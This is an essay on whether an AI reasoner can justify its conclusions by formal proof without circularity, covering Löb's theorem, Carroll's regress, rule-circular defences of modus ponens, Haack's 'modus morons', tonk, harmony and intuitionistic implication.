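# Can an AI System Justify Its Conclusions by Proof Without Arguing in a Circle?

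## What it means for a machine to justify a conclusion by proof

A formal proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an agreed starting point or follows from earlier sentences by an agreed rule. Computers can search for such proofs and check them. When an AI system proves a conclusion this way, it gives better support than a confident guess, because anyone with a checking program can check each line. But the support is only as good as the starting points, the rules and the checking program, and someone may ask why those deserve trust. If the system answers with another proof from the same starting points and rules, it seems to argue in a circle.

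The worry about circularity is much older than computers. Descartes tried to show that his clear and distinct perceptions are true, using premises that themselves rested on clear and distinct perceptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that he quickly learned his readers considered this viciously circular. Philosophers and logicians agree that some circular arguments are worthless, but disagree about whether all of them are.

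### A small formal system

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes a formal system, roughly, as a set of axioms and rules of inference. An axiom is a sentence that one may write down without deriving it, and a rule of inference permits one to derive a new sentence from earlier ones. The system also needs a fixed language that determines which strings of symbols count as sentences. Importantly, a program must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step correctly applies one of the rules. The program can then also decide whether a given text is a proof.

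The following proof uses a toy system with two axioms and one rule, modus ponens, which lets one infer B from A and "if A then B".

1. 12 is divisible by 4. (axiom)
2. If 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even. (axiom)
3. 12 is even. (from 1 and 2, by modus ponens)

A program can check this proof without any knowledge of numbers. It looks up the first two lines in the list of axioms, and for the third it searches for two earlier lines of the right shape. This mechanical checking is the great strength of formal proof, but it is also why a proof by itself guarantees so little. If we replace 12 with 13 throughout, including in the axioms, the program also accepts the new proof, although 13 is not even.

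The altered system is not sound, meaning that not everything it proves is true. It is still consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, because its two axioms and one rule yield "13 is even" and nothing that conflicts with it. Consistency is the weaker property. A sound system is always consistent, because two contradictory sentences cannot both be true, but a consistent system can have false axioms and prove false conclusions. An inconsistent system with ordinary logic is much worse, since it proves every sentence of its language.

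A sentence is provable only relative to a particular system. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a sentence that has no proof in one system trivially has a proof in another, since we can add the sentence as an axiom. Knowing that a machine has a proof of something therefore tells us very little unless we also know which system the proof is in.

Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. In *Gödel's Proof*, Suber warns against confusing a test for whether a text is a proof with a test for whether a sentence has a proof. Systems of any real strength have the first test but usually lack the second. A program that checks a finished proof always gives an answer, but a search for a proof may run forever.

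The standard example of a strong system is Peano arithmetic. It has axioms for adding one, for addition and for multiplication, and a scheme of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. There is one induction axiom for each property expressible in the language, so there are infinitely many, but a program can still recognise them by their form. Peano arithmetic matters here because it is strong enough to describe proofs. Logicians assign a number, called a Gödel number, to every sentence and every proof, so that "this text is a proof of that sentence" becomes a very long but ordinary statement about two numbers. Prov(A) is the arithmetical statement that A has a proof in the system under discussion. A system that contains arithmetic can therefore contain sentences about what it can prove, and these sentences cause most of the difficulty.

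### The machine M and the sentence A0

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes the problem as one facing a machine, mostly using cases adapted from a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. The machine, M, reasons in a formal system S that contains Peano arithmetic. M may take a certain action only once it has established a certain sentence, A0. For example, A0 could be "the new sorting program puts every list in the right order", and the action could be replacing the old program with the new one.

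M may act once it has proved A0. Suppose that, to save itself work, M builds an assistant that reasons in the same system S and signals M whenever it finds a proof of A0. M can establish that the assistant works in S and makes no mistakes, so when the signal arrives, M can conclude that A0 has a proof in S, written Prov(A0). But M needs A0 in order to act, and to derive A0 from Prov(A0) it needs the sentence "if Prov(A0) then A0". If S does not prove that sentence, M has to fetch the assistant's proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

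The second case involves no assistant, and Weaver concludes from it that "Evidently M cannot even trust itself." M may find a short proof that a proof of A0 exists, and even a procedure that would certainly write that proof out, although the proof is far too long for any machine to produce. M then has Prov(A0) but will never have A0.

For a human reader the gap between A0 and Prov(A0) is easy to miss, because we move from "there is a proof of it" to "it is true" without noticing a step. The step is only as good as the system. In the altered toy system above, "13 is even" has a proof, and it is false. What M lacks in both cases is an instance of the soundness scheme, the collection of statements "if Prov(A) then A", one for each sentence A of the system's language. (By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of ordinary strength proves such a statement only when it already proves A, so M cannot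 simply go and derive the ones it needs.)

Weaver accepts that this is a silly way to write a licence for these two cases. M's designers can rewrite it so that proving Prov(A0) permits the action, as proving A0 already does. M can then act on the assistant's signal, but the designers have decided, from outside S, that a proof in S is good enough, so M no longer has to establish this itself. The rewritten licence also still fails to cover the case where M proves "A0 or Prov(A0)" but can't prove either half. Intuitively, proving the combined sentence should be enough, since A0 seems to follow from either half, but inferring A0 from Prov(A0) uses the soundness scheme again.

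### Three questions for M

Suppose M has printed a full proof of A0 and someone is still not satisfied. This person might be asking any of three different things.

The first question is why anyone should accept M's premises. M could respond by proving a challenged premise, which is always possible in a formal system because an axiom on a line by itself counts as its own proof. But such a proof gives no one a reason to accept the premise. The argument is premise-circular, meaning that its premises include its conclusion or something accepted only because of that conclusion. *Is Validity Circular?* (Fulmer, 2024) uses a textbook case as one of its test examples: "God exists and inspired the Bible; therefore God exists." The second part of the definition covers less blatant circles, such as trusting a clerk because his ledger shows no theft, and trusting the ledger because the clerk is honest.

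Fulmer shows how hard it is to define premise-circularity by the sentences alone, without asking why anybody accepts them. If an argument is circular only when its conclusion appears word for word among its premises, the definition misses the example about the Bible. If an argument is circular whenever its premises cannot be true without its conclusion being true, the definition covers that example but also every other valid argument, since that is what "valid" means. John Stuart Mill had already discussed the worry that every valid syllogism begs the question, because its conclusion may contain nothing that the premises did not assume. Fulmer treats this as a puzzle and does not claim that valid reasoning is worthless. For M, it is enough to ask what grounds there are for a premise and whether they depend on the conclusion.

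The doubter's second question concerns the rules. Even if we grant the premises of the toy proof, why may M go from lines 1 and 2 to line 3? M might offer an argument that modus ponens is reliable. An argument for the reliability of a rule is rule-circular when one of its steps uses that rule. Dogramaci (2010), in *Knowledge of Validity*, gives an example: Mom says that modus ponens is valid; if Mom says that modus ponens is valid, then it is valid; therefore it is valid. Neither premise asserts the conclusion, and one could have separate grounds for both, even good ones if Mom is a logician. But the argument is rule-circular because the step from the premises to the conclusion uses modus ponens.

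It is much less clear whether this sort of circle does any harm. An argument that may assume its own conclusion can "prove" anything, as Boghossian (2001) observes in *Knowledge of Logic*, but permission to use modus ponens does not by itself guarantee that suitable premises for defending modus ponens exist. Adding the rule's reliability as an extra premise does not avoid the circle, because applying that premise takes a further step, which would need a premise of its own. Lewis Carroll made this regress famous in 1895.

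Someone might accept every axiom of S and every application of its rules and still ask the third question: why believe that whatever M proves is true? Going through individual proofs does not answer this, because the question is about S in general. M itself is the best example, since in the case of the assistant it accepts all the axioms and rules that the assistant uses but does not prove "if Prov(A0) then A0". If M answered the question by giving a proof in S that everything provable in S is true, the answer would be a self-endorsement, which is a system's own statement that whatever it proves is true, or is acceptable in some weaker sense.

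The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, compared trying to vindicate reason by reasoning to asking a man whether he is honest. An honest man and a liar would both say yes. The comparison also fits formal systems, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence of its language, including every instance of its own soundness scheme. If M did produce a proof in S that S is sound, we could not tell from that proof alone whether S was sound or inconsistent.

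The ordinary argument for a system's soundness is that its axioms are true and its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, so every line of every proof is true. People who already accept the axioms and rules of S can give this argument from outside S. The difficulty arises when M has to give the argument for S's soundness within S itself.

### Having a justification and giving one

So far "justify" has covered both the activity of giving a justification and the property of being justified. Boghossian separates the two and asks his own question about the property. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, builds much of his case on the same distinction. A person can be justified without being able to give a justification. For example, the way a colleague looks, talks and acts may give me good reason to think that he is angry, even if I cannot say which features of his behaviour I am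 going by.

Alston's main example is the reliability of the senses. Suppose I collect many beliefs that people have formed by looking and listening, find that nearly all of them are correct, and conclude that sense perception is reliable. The conclusion is not among the premises, so this is not what Alston calls logical circularity. But I had to use my senses to check the beliefs. To confirm that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, for example, I had to look, or look at a photograph, or read an instrument. Alston calls this reliance on the senses to show that they are reliable epistemic circularity.

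He argues that the argument can still give me a justification I did not have before. It can if seeing a goldfinch, with no reason to suspect a mistake, is enough to justify believing that there is one, without a prior justification for the claim that eyesight is reliable. My premises are then justified and can support the conclusion. But the argument cannot persuade someone who really distrusts the senses, because that person will not accept that there is a goldfinch.

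Richard Fumerton, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks the problem goes further. He holds that using perception to justify the reliability of perception is a "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity" whoever the audience is, and that a theory which allows it must be false. Alston later conceded part of this point. He accepted that the track record of crystal-ball gazing can also show it to be reliable, if it is, and that this does not help anyone who wants to know which sources to trust.

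If every belief and rule of inference needed a non-circular justification, and so did everything used in that justification, and so on, nobody would have any justified beliefs. Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, grant that a thinker cannot need all this, though they are unhappy with the idea that justification may simply stop at a basic rule of inference.

Applied to M, the distinction gives two verdicts on the same proof. If S is sound and the proof of A0 contains no error, M's conclusion may have all the justification it needs, even though M can print nothing that would satisfy someone who doubts S. It also matters who the doubter is. As Dogramaci explains, philosophers who defend rule-circular arguments want to know how those of us who already reason by modus ponens could be justified in believing that it is valid. They do not aim these arguments at a sceptic who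 refuses to reason that way, and the person deciding whether to let M install the sorting program is hardly ever such a sceptic. She accepts modus ponens and arithmetic, but wants to know whether M's code implements S and whether the axioms about the sorting program are right. There may well be evidence on those questions that does not come from M.

### The main views

One sceptical view is that attempts to justify deduction run into problems like the notorious ones about induction, so no reasoner can justify its own logic. The standard reference for this view is *The Justification of Deduction* (Haack, 1976). Boghossian, and Michael Dummett before him, hold that some rule-circular arguments do justify their conclusions, at least for people who already use the rule. Weaver proposes that a system can endorse all its own theorems if it claims only that each is assertible, meaning that there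 is a rationally compelling case for it, which is weaker than claiming that it is true. A fourth view gives up the demand for proof and rests self-trust on probability. It follows Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, which is the starting point of *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). Many people who build proof software would rather not use the prover to establish its own reliability, and instead trust a separate, much smaller program that only checks finished proofs.

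## Whether a rule of inference can be used to justify itself

If a doubter accepts all of M's axioms and asks only why M may use modus ponens, M cannot answer by adding the rule to its premises. Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why.

### The Tortoise's notebook

The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down a step from Euclid. Slightly reworded, it is:

- (A) Two things that equal the same thing equal each other.
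- (B) These two sides of the triangle equal the same thing.
- (Z) These two sides of the triangle equal each other.

The Tortoise imagines two readers who do not yet have to accept Z. The first accepts that Z follows from A and B, but not that A and B are true. The second accepts A and B, but not that Z follows from them. The Tortoise plays the second reader and asks Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

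Achilles asks it to accept the missing conditional:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees at once, as long as Achilles writes C in his notebook. Achilles now expects it to accept Z. The Tortoise replies that someone might accept A, B and C and still fail to see that Z follows from them, so Achilles needs a further premise:

- (D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

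The Tortoise accepts D just as readily, then has Achilles write down E, which is the same conditional with D added to its conditions. Months later the notebook is nearly full. By the Tortoise's count they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million still to come.

The Tortoise accepts every sentence Achilles offers except Z, so adding another sentence doesn't help. Z appears in C only as the second half of a longer sentence, and someone still has to detach it and write it on its own line. Adding D does not accomplish this, because Z is only a part of D too, and the same is true of E and every later entry. A formal system with a million axioms and no rules of inference proves those axioms and nothing else, so it does not prove Z unless Z is one of them.

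Achilles went wrong by treating a rule as a missing premise. C is true, but people who reason normally don't need it to get from A and B to Z. The regress gives no reason to think that modus ponens ever leads to a false conclusion, but it does mean that premises can't replace the rule. Defending the rule takes an argument, and that argument will need rules too.

### The truth-table argument and Haack's parallel

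The usual argument for modus ponens starts from the truth table for implication, which gives the truth value of A → B for each combination of truth values of A and B.

| A | B | A → B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

A and A → B are both true only in the top row, and B is true there as well. So modus ponens never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Gullberg and Lindström (2007), in *Semantics and the Justification of Deductive Inference*, write the argument out step by step. In words, it runs:

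1. "A" is true and "A → B" is true. (assumption)
2. "A" is true. (from 1)
3. "A → B" is true. (from 1)
4. If "A → B" is true, then, if "A" is true, "B" is true. (truth table for →)
5. If "A" is true, "B" is true. (from 3 and 4, by modus ponens)
6. "B" is true. (from 2 and 5, by modus ponens)
7. So if "A" and "A → B" are both true, "B" is true. (from 1 to 6)

Lines 5 and 6 use the rule whose reliability is in question. The argument is rule-circular but not premise-circular, since the conclusion is not among the premises and accepting the truth table doesn't depend on it. Gullberg and Lindström think no cleverer argument would avoid this circularity. If the basic rules are independent of one another, a deductive argument for one of them has to use either that rule or a derived rule whose proof depends on it.

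Haack does not object that this argument begs the question. Her complaint, as Varzi (1998) explains in his review of her *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic*, is that arguments of this sort are undiscriminating, because a bad rule can have one too. Her example is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which goes from B and A → B to A. For instance, if 6 is divisible by 4, then 6 is even; 6 is even; therefore 6 is divisible by 4. Haack calls this rule "modus morons" and gives it a truth-table defence of its own:

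1. "B" is true and "A → B" is true. (assumption)
2. If "B" is true, then "A → B" is true. (from 1, since "A → B" is true anyway)
3. If "A" is true, then, if "B" is true, "A → B" is true. (truth table for →)
4. "A" is true. (from 2 and 3, by modus morons)

Line 3 has the form "if X then Y", where Y is line 2, so modus morons lets us infer X from lines 2 and 3. The first three lines are correct by anyone's standards. The last step is a fallacy, but that can't make this argument worse than the one for modus ponens, because the arguments are about which of the two rules is valid.

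Haack compares both arguments to the claim that induction usually works because it has usually worked in the cases we have observed. Most philosophers agree that this claim should not persuade someone who doubts induction, and she thinks a deductive defence of deduction is no better. An inductive defence of deduction would be too weak, because a rule can work in some cases without being valid.

The third row of the table, where B and A → B are true and A is false, refutes modus morons for anyone who reasons normally. It may not persuade people who reason by modus morons. They will conclude from the row that A is false and from their rule that A is true, and whether they then give up the rule depends on how they reason about contradictions. Still, the two rules are not quite alike, since modus ponens never conflicts with the table in this way.

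### A reasoner who lacks the rule

The philosopher Saul Kripke drew a further lesson from Carroll's dialogue, as Devitt and Roberts recount in *Changing Our Logic* (2023), and Romina Padró developed it as the adoption problem. In the standard example, a man called Harry has never inferred in accordance with universal instantiation, the rule for moving from a claim about everything of some kind to a claim about one such thing. Harry accepts that all the files on a disk are backups and sees that a particular file is on the disk, but he does not conclude that this file is a backup.

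We might try to help Harry by telling him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. If he believes us, he still has to apply this principle to his statement about the disk. But the principle is itself a universal statement, so applying it means going from "every universal statement implies its instances" to "this universal statement implies its instances", which is the step he cannot take. He could use our advice only if he already had the rule, in which case he would not need it. Modus ponens raises the same difficulty, because a statement of it is a conditional, and a person needs modus ponens to apply a conditional.

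In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, Padró describes adoption as a process with two phases, in which someone accepts a principle and then, in virtue of accepting it, develops a practice of inferring in accordance with it. *On the Adoption Problem and Meta-Logical Monism* (2022) adds that for Padró the link between the phases cannot be merely causal, because the principle has to guide Harry. Months of drill might well give Harry the habit of instantiating universal statements, but that would not count as adopting the principle.

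The problem affects only certain basic rules. Someone who already has universal instantiation and modus ponens can adopt the rule that takes "not not A" to A, because they can apply its general statement to a particular case and infer the conclusion. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, argue that Kripke's version of the problem depends on natural but resistible assumptions, though they think a related problem remains for a significant class of basic principles. Kripke concluded that, in an important sense, we cannot revise logic. Fiore (2022) disputes that inference in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*.

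The adoption problem supports only a modest point for the sceptic about justification. Nobody can acquire a basic rule by accepting an argument for it, since anyone who can follow the argument already has the rule. This limits what such an argument can achieve, but it is not evidence against the rule.

### Explaining a rule to people who already use it

Dummett defends rule-circular arguments by distinguishing between suasive and explanatory arguments, as Gullberg and Lindström describe. A suasive argument starts from premises that the audience accepts and persuades it of a conclusion that it did not accept before. No rule-circular argument can do this for someone who really doubts the rule. An explanatory argument is for people who already accept the conclusion and want to know why it is true. Since they already accept the rule, relying on it in the argument does not spoil the explanation.

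The truth-table argument can be explanatory in this sense. People who reason by modus ponens learn from it that the rule preserves truth and that it does so because of what → means. Prawitz (2017) notes in *To Explain Deduction* that Dummett distinguished several levels of justification. The deepest involves explaining deduction, in particular how it can be both legitimate and useful for gaining knowledge.

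Haack replied in 1982 that the distinction between persuasive and explanatory arguments cannot be maintained. On Varzi's account, she argued that we still need to be persuaded of deduction even though we already believe in it, because otherwise any belief that everybody holds would count as justified. She also argued that if an explanatory argument may be circular, then one can be given for the fallacious rule modus morons and for the rules of non-classical logics that compete with classical logic.

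I think Haack is right that the explanation supplies no independent evidence. But it can fail, so it is more than a formality. As Gullberg and Lindström point out, people who try to justify their own logic may find that their considered view of validity supports a different logic. For example, those who explain validity in terms of proof instead of truth can usually no longer defend "A or not A" for every sentence A.

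Dummett's distinction leaves open why people may use modus ponens before anyone has explained it to them. Boghossian looks for an answer between two others. One is that thinkers must know that a rule preserves truth before they may use it, which starts the Tortoise's regress. The other is that the rule only has to preserve truth in fact. This would wrongly permit someone to jump straight from the axioms of arithmetic to a theorem whose proof fills a book, though they would be following a truth-preserving rule only by luck.

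Boghossian's own proposal is that a fundamental rule must be "meaning-constituting", a view that *Deviant Rules* (Bloch, Pleitz and colleagues, 2016) quotes with approval. Someone who accepts "if it is raining, the match is off" and "it is raining", but sees no reason to conclude that the match is off, apparently doesn't mean by "if" what the rest of us mean. If using modus ponens is part of understanding "if", then anyone who understands the premises is entitled to use the rule. Boghossian calls this entitlement blind, because it doesn't require the thinker to see beforehand that the rule is valid. Such a thinker may take every step of the truth-table argument, including lines 5 and 6, and so can reach a justified belief that modus ponens is valid.

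Alston reaches a similar result without a theory of meaning. He calls a source of belief basic if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source, and he finds it plausible that deductive reasoning is basic, like perception and memory. His argument against demanding further justification parallels Carroll's. Suppose that a condition C cannot justify a belief unless the believer is also justified in thinking that C is a sign of truth. Let D be C together with that further justified belief. By the same reasoning, D is not enough without a justified belief that D is a sign of truth, and so on without end. If anyone is to have justified beliefs, some condition has to be sufficient by itself, and Alston asks, "if at some point, why not at the outset?"

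He also says the circular argument is useful because it can take people from relying on a source in practice to explicitly accepting that it is reliable. Descartes was in roughly this position, since he kept using his faculties while wondering whether he had adequate reasons to trust them.

Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic Circularity and Non-Inferential Justification*, argues that defences like Alston's face a dilemma. If premises are very easy to justify, the crystal ball problem returns. A man could also become justified in trusting his eyesight by looking at a mug, then at a clock, and concluding each time that his eyes are working, without ever making an independent check. If we require evidence for the premises, they come to depend on the conclusion, and the argument is premise-circular after all. I think this is a good reason not to treat a circular argument as a test of reliability. It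 does not show that people who reason by modus ponens lack a right to do so, and Sosna himself thinks that some circularity is part of any justification that does not come from inference.

One could also try to avoid the circle by having deduction and induction support each other. Huber (2017), in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, argues that a deductive argument justifies induction relative to one cognitive goal, and an inductive argument justifies deduction relative to another. He holds that neither argument is circular, because the goals differ. But he does not claim to have justified deduction and induction together relative to both goals, so a problem remains for people who have both, as most of us do.

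### Yudkowsky on minds that already reason

In *Created Already In Motion* (2008), Yudkowsky treats Carroll's dialogue as a question about how a mind has to work. He argues that the Tortoise needs what he calls a dynamic, a mental process that adds Y to its beliefs whenever they include X and "if X then Y". The dynamic is something the mind does, not another sentence stored in it. A rock has no such process, so reading conditionals to it cannot make it draw a conclusion.

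A reader objected that the mind would then need a second dynamic telling it to run the first, and a third for the second. But a dynamic simply runs. The objection would be right if a dynamic were a text that the mind had to look up and obey. Another reader raised the more troubling objection that having to start somewhere does not mean one has started in the right place.

Yudkowsky discusses this worry for induction in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He imagines beings who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks them why they stick to a method that never works, they answer that it has never worked before, which is an excellent reason by their standards. They are the inductive counterpart of people who reason by modus morons.

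He responds by continuing to use his own methods to examine those methods, because he has no others. He asks how well induction seems to work, and whether natural selection would have favoured brains that learn from experience. To distinguish this from ordinary circular logic, he describes a sheet of paper with two claims written on it: that everything on the sheet is true, and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. A person who believed the sheet could not explain how its contents came to match the facts, whereas evolution explains how brains that learn from experience came to form beliefs that do.

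In *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky says his view comes from thinking about an AI considering a change to its own code for induction. He thinks the AI may use induction to answer whether induction works, because this is a question about what to expect next. But it would be plainly circular to explain why induction works by saying "because induction works". He admits that he has not formalised the difference between a harmless loop and circular logic.

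I think this is a serious gap. The evolutionary account persuades us because we already assess evidence inductively, and the beings who expect every pattern to break could dismiss it by their own standards. Yudkowsky does establish that we can examine our methods without having to justify them from nothing. He is also right that an AI would be worse off if it discarded induction for lack of a non-circular argument.

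### A connective whose rules certify themselves

The hardest test for all these defences is "tonk", a connective (a word that joins sentences, as "and" and "or" do) that Arthur Prior introduced in 1960. It has two rules. From A, we may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", we may infer B. Together, they let us infer any sentence from any other. For example, from "12 is even" we can infer "12 is even tonk 13 is even", and from that we can infer "13 is even".

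Gullberg and Lindström show how people who used tonk could argue that its first rule is valid:

1. "A" is true. (assumption)
2. "A" is true tonk "A tonk B" is true. (from 1, by the first tonk rule)
3. "A tonk B" is true. (from 2, by the second tonk rule)
4. So if "A" is true, "A tonk B" is true. (from 1 to 3)

A similar argument supports the second rule. Philosophers call this the bad company objection to rule-circular justification. If the argument for modus ponens is acceptable because people who use the rule were already entitled to it, defenders need to explain why people who use tonk were not entitled to theirs.

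Gullberg and Lindström answer that a rule-circular justification has to come from inside a community of reasoners, and that tonk could have no such community because people who may infer anything from anything have no deductive practice. Boghossian's requirement that the rule constitute a meaning can also exclude tonk, provided that tonk's rules fail to give the word any meaning. Both answers seem reasonable, but without a general account of which rules can give a word a meaning, they exclude tonk only by stipulation.

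The best-developed account uses harmony, Dummett's term for a fit between the rule for introducing a connective and the rule for drawing conclusions from it. The idea goes back to the logician Gerhard Gentzen, who wrote in 1934 that the introduction rules are, so to speak, definitions of the logical signs and that the other rules are only consequences of them. The usual way to introduce A → B is to derive B from the assumption A. Modus ponens then yields nothing beyond what this derivation provides, because once we have A, we can use the derivation to reach B without the conditional.

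Tonk fails this test because we may introduce "A tonk B" from A alone, without any derivation of B, and its second rule then lets us infer B. Modus morons also fails, because a derivation of B from A does not give us a derivation of A from B.

Bloch and colleagues use this to answer Haack, with several further points. One of them concerns truth tables. The usual introduction rule requires that A → B be true in the third row, where A is false and B is true, while modus morons preserves truth only if it is false there. So no truth table fits both rules. They also show that modus morons together with the usual introduction rule proves every sentence. A short derivation makes this vivid:

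1. 0 = 0. (axiom)
2. If 13 is even, then 0 = 0. (from 1, since 0 = 0 holds whatever we assume)
3. 13 is even. (from 1 and 2, by modus morons)

In *The Grounds of Logic*, Haack (2016) said she had never thought modus morons was a good rule, and agreed that, like tonk, it would wreak havoc in any logical system. But she said we still need to explain exactly what "consequence" means when we call one rule a consequence of another.

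Gentzen stated the idea of harmony decades before Prior invented tonk or Haack wrote about modus morons, and for other reasons, so it is not an ad hoc restriction. But its exact content is still unsettled. Bloch and colleagues acknowledge several serious accounts of harmony and think this is probably a good thing, because a uniquely correct account would settle the dispute over negation between classical logic and its main rival. So harmony separates modus ponens from modus morons but does not answer part of Haack's complaint, that more than one logic can defend itself from the inside. We also use ordinary logic when we apply the test, and people who reason with tonk could "prove" that tonk is harmonious, because tonk lets them prove anything.

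### What this means for M

M avoids the Tortoise's regress because its program contains an instruction that adds B to the list of proved sentences whenever A and A → B are both on the list. M carries out this instruction without inferring it from a premise or looking up a sentence that permits the step. If the designers had left out the instruction and stored "if A and A → B are true, B is true" among the axioms instead, M would fill its memory with conditionals and never reach Z.

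The designers can also give M a new rule by editing its code, which is closer to training Harry than to advising him. Even a program that reads its rules from a file does not learn modus ponens by being told it. To use a rule from the file, the program must already be able to match a general rule to a particular pair of sentences and then do what the rule prescribes. That amounts to applying universal instantiation and modus ponens, so somebody must have built this ability into the program.

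A bad rule can be defended in the same way. Suppose the designers mistakenly build a machine that adds A whenever B and A → B are on the list. It runs as smoothly as M and can print Haack's four-line defence of its rule. It can also prove "if A0 then 0 = 0" by the usual rule for conditionals, and from this and 0 = 0 it derives A0 by its own rule. It then replaces the old sorting program with the new one, whether or not the new one can sort.

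M's printed defense of modus ponens is therefore a poor reason to trust its rules, since the faulty machine can print one for modus morons. The designers have better evidence because they reason by modus ponens themselves and can inspect the code to see whether it implements this rule. Huber similarly argues that people can be good at induction without knowing how it works or whether anyone can justify it, but that they need to know this if they want to hand the task over to computers.

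They can also search the machine's output for a contradiction. The faulty machine proves 0 = 1 as easily as it proves A0, but a machine with true axioms and truth-preserving rules never proves 0 = 1. Finding 0 = 1 would therefore show that something is wrong with the axioms, the rules or the code. A search that finds no contradiction doesn't show that the machine is sound, because a contradiction may appear later in the output, and even a consistent machine can prove false statements.

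## How a proof of an implication can presuppose implication

Truth tables explain A → B by the truth values of A and B, while harmony explains it by derivations of B from A. Constructive mathematicians explain every connective in the second way, by saying what would count as a proof of a sentence containing it. Their school goes back to the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, whose intuitionism treats mathematics as mental constructions. His student Arend Heyting worked out the logic of intuitionism around 1930.

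### A proof as a method

Dean and Kurokawa (2016), in *Kreisel’s Theory of Constructions, the Kreisel-Goodman Paradox, and the Second Clause*, list the usual explanations:

- A proof of "A and B" consists of a proof of A and a proof of B.
- A proof of "A or B" consists of a proof of A or a proof of B.
- A proof of A → B is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "not A" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of a contradiction.

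Take the implication "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even". We prove that n is divisible by 4 by producing a whole number k with n = 4k, and that n is even by producing a whole number j with n = 2j. The method "double k" turns a proof of the first kind into one of the second. For n = 12, it turns 3 into 6, and 12 = 2 × 6.

On this reading, modus ponens hardly needs a defence. Someone who has proved A → B has a method for turning any proof of A into a proof of B, so if they also have a proof of A, they can apply the method to it and get a proof of B. The explanation also covers sentences that nobody knows to be true or false.

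### Where the circle comes in

The trouble is in the words "any proof of A". In the example we could say what all the proofs of A look like without mentioning implication. In general we can't, since a proof of A may use any mathematics whatever. Van Atten (2017), in *Predicativity and parametric polymorphism of Brouwerian implication*, gives a very short case:

1. (A → B) → A
2. A → B
3. A (from 1 and 2, by modus ponens)

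A proof of A of this kind contains a proof of A → B. So we can't first say what the proofs of A are and then explain a proof of A → B as a method that works on all of them.

The logician Georg Kreisel remarked, as Dean and Kurokawa recount, that some sentences A have natural proofs of this kind. *Natural constructive proofs of A via A -> B, proof paradoxes, and impredicativity* connects his remark with the Greek geometers' method of analysis and synthesis. A geometer would suppose the required figure was already drawn, work out what had to be true of it, and then use those findings to draw it.

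A definition is impredicative if it defines a thing by reference to a totality that includes it. Many such definitions are harmless. For example, "the largest number in {1, 2, 3}" picks out 3 by reference to a set that contains 3, but we can list that set beforehand. Van Atten contrasts this with the set of all subsets of an infinite set, which set theorists define by reference to the totality of all sets. No procedure constructs those subsets one by one, so a constructivist can't start from the totality and pick out the member.

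The definition of a proof of A → B seems to be of the second kind. It requires f to be a function such that, for every x in the totality of proofs, if x is a proof of A, then f(x) is a proof of B. But f is a proof of A → B, so it belongs to that totality too. If we had to build the whole totality before building f, we could never finish.

Mathematicians who think that all proofs already exist, whether or not anyone has found them, can accept this, since they can describe f by its relation to the other proofs. Intuitionists hold that proofs come into being as people construct them, and deny that there is a totality of all proofs. Their position is more awkward because their explanation of → seems to need such a totality.

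The same definition is also circular in a second, less serious way, because it explains "if A then B" using a sentence that contains "if". Dean and Kurokawa reply that we may read the inner "if" as the truth table defines it, provided we can always tell whether something is a proof of A. Their reply doesn't address the circle that comes from the word "any".

None of this makes a formal derivation circular. To derive A → B in the usual way, M assumes A, derives B from it, and then writes A → B, which no longer depends on A as an assumption. A checking program checks only these lines. It does not run through all possible proofs of A, and A → B need not appear before the last line. The circle arises only when we justify this rule and modus ponens by saying what a proof of A → B is.

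### Gödel's objection and Kuroda's

Kurt Gödel questioned the constructive reading in a lecture in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 December 1933. He wanted to prove that ordinary arithmetic is consistent and asked whether Heyting's logic could help. His example was "if p, then not not p", which on Heyting's reading means that, given any proof of p, one can reduce "not p" to absurdity. Gödel allowed "any" only for totalities that some finite procedure generates, and he held that the totality of all proofs is not one.

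Dean and Kurokawa take Gödel to be raising the problem of impredicativity. On their reading, nobody can generate the proofs step by step because the explanation of negation already refers to all of them. Van Atten thinks Gödel's complaint was that the collection of proofs is vague. Nobody can say where it ends, since by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem no single consistent formal system contains them all.

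Gödel had argued against impredicative definitions earlier in the same lecture, but he did not raise that objection against Heyting. He said that the proofs have no generating procedure and that Heyting's axioms "nevertheless" apply "any" to them. If he had been objecting to impredicativity, he would have needed a word like "because" instead of "nevertheless". The first manuscript in which he calls intuitionistic logic impredicative dates from about 1970. The wording favours van Atten's view that Gödel's objection was to vagueness, although van Atten allows that Gödel may have seen both problems and thought vagueness more important to mention.

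The two objections need different answers. Drawing a sharp boundary around the proofs would remove the vagueness, but the definition of f would still refer to a collection that contains f.

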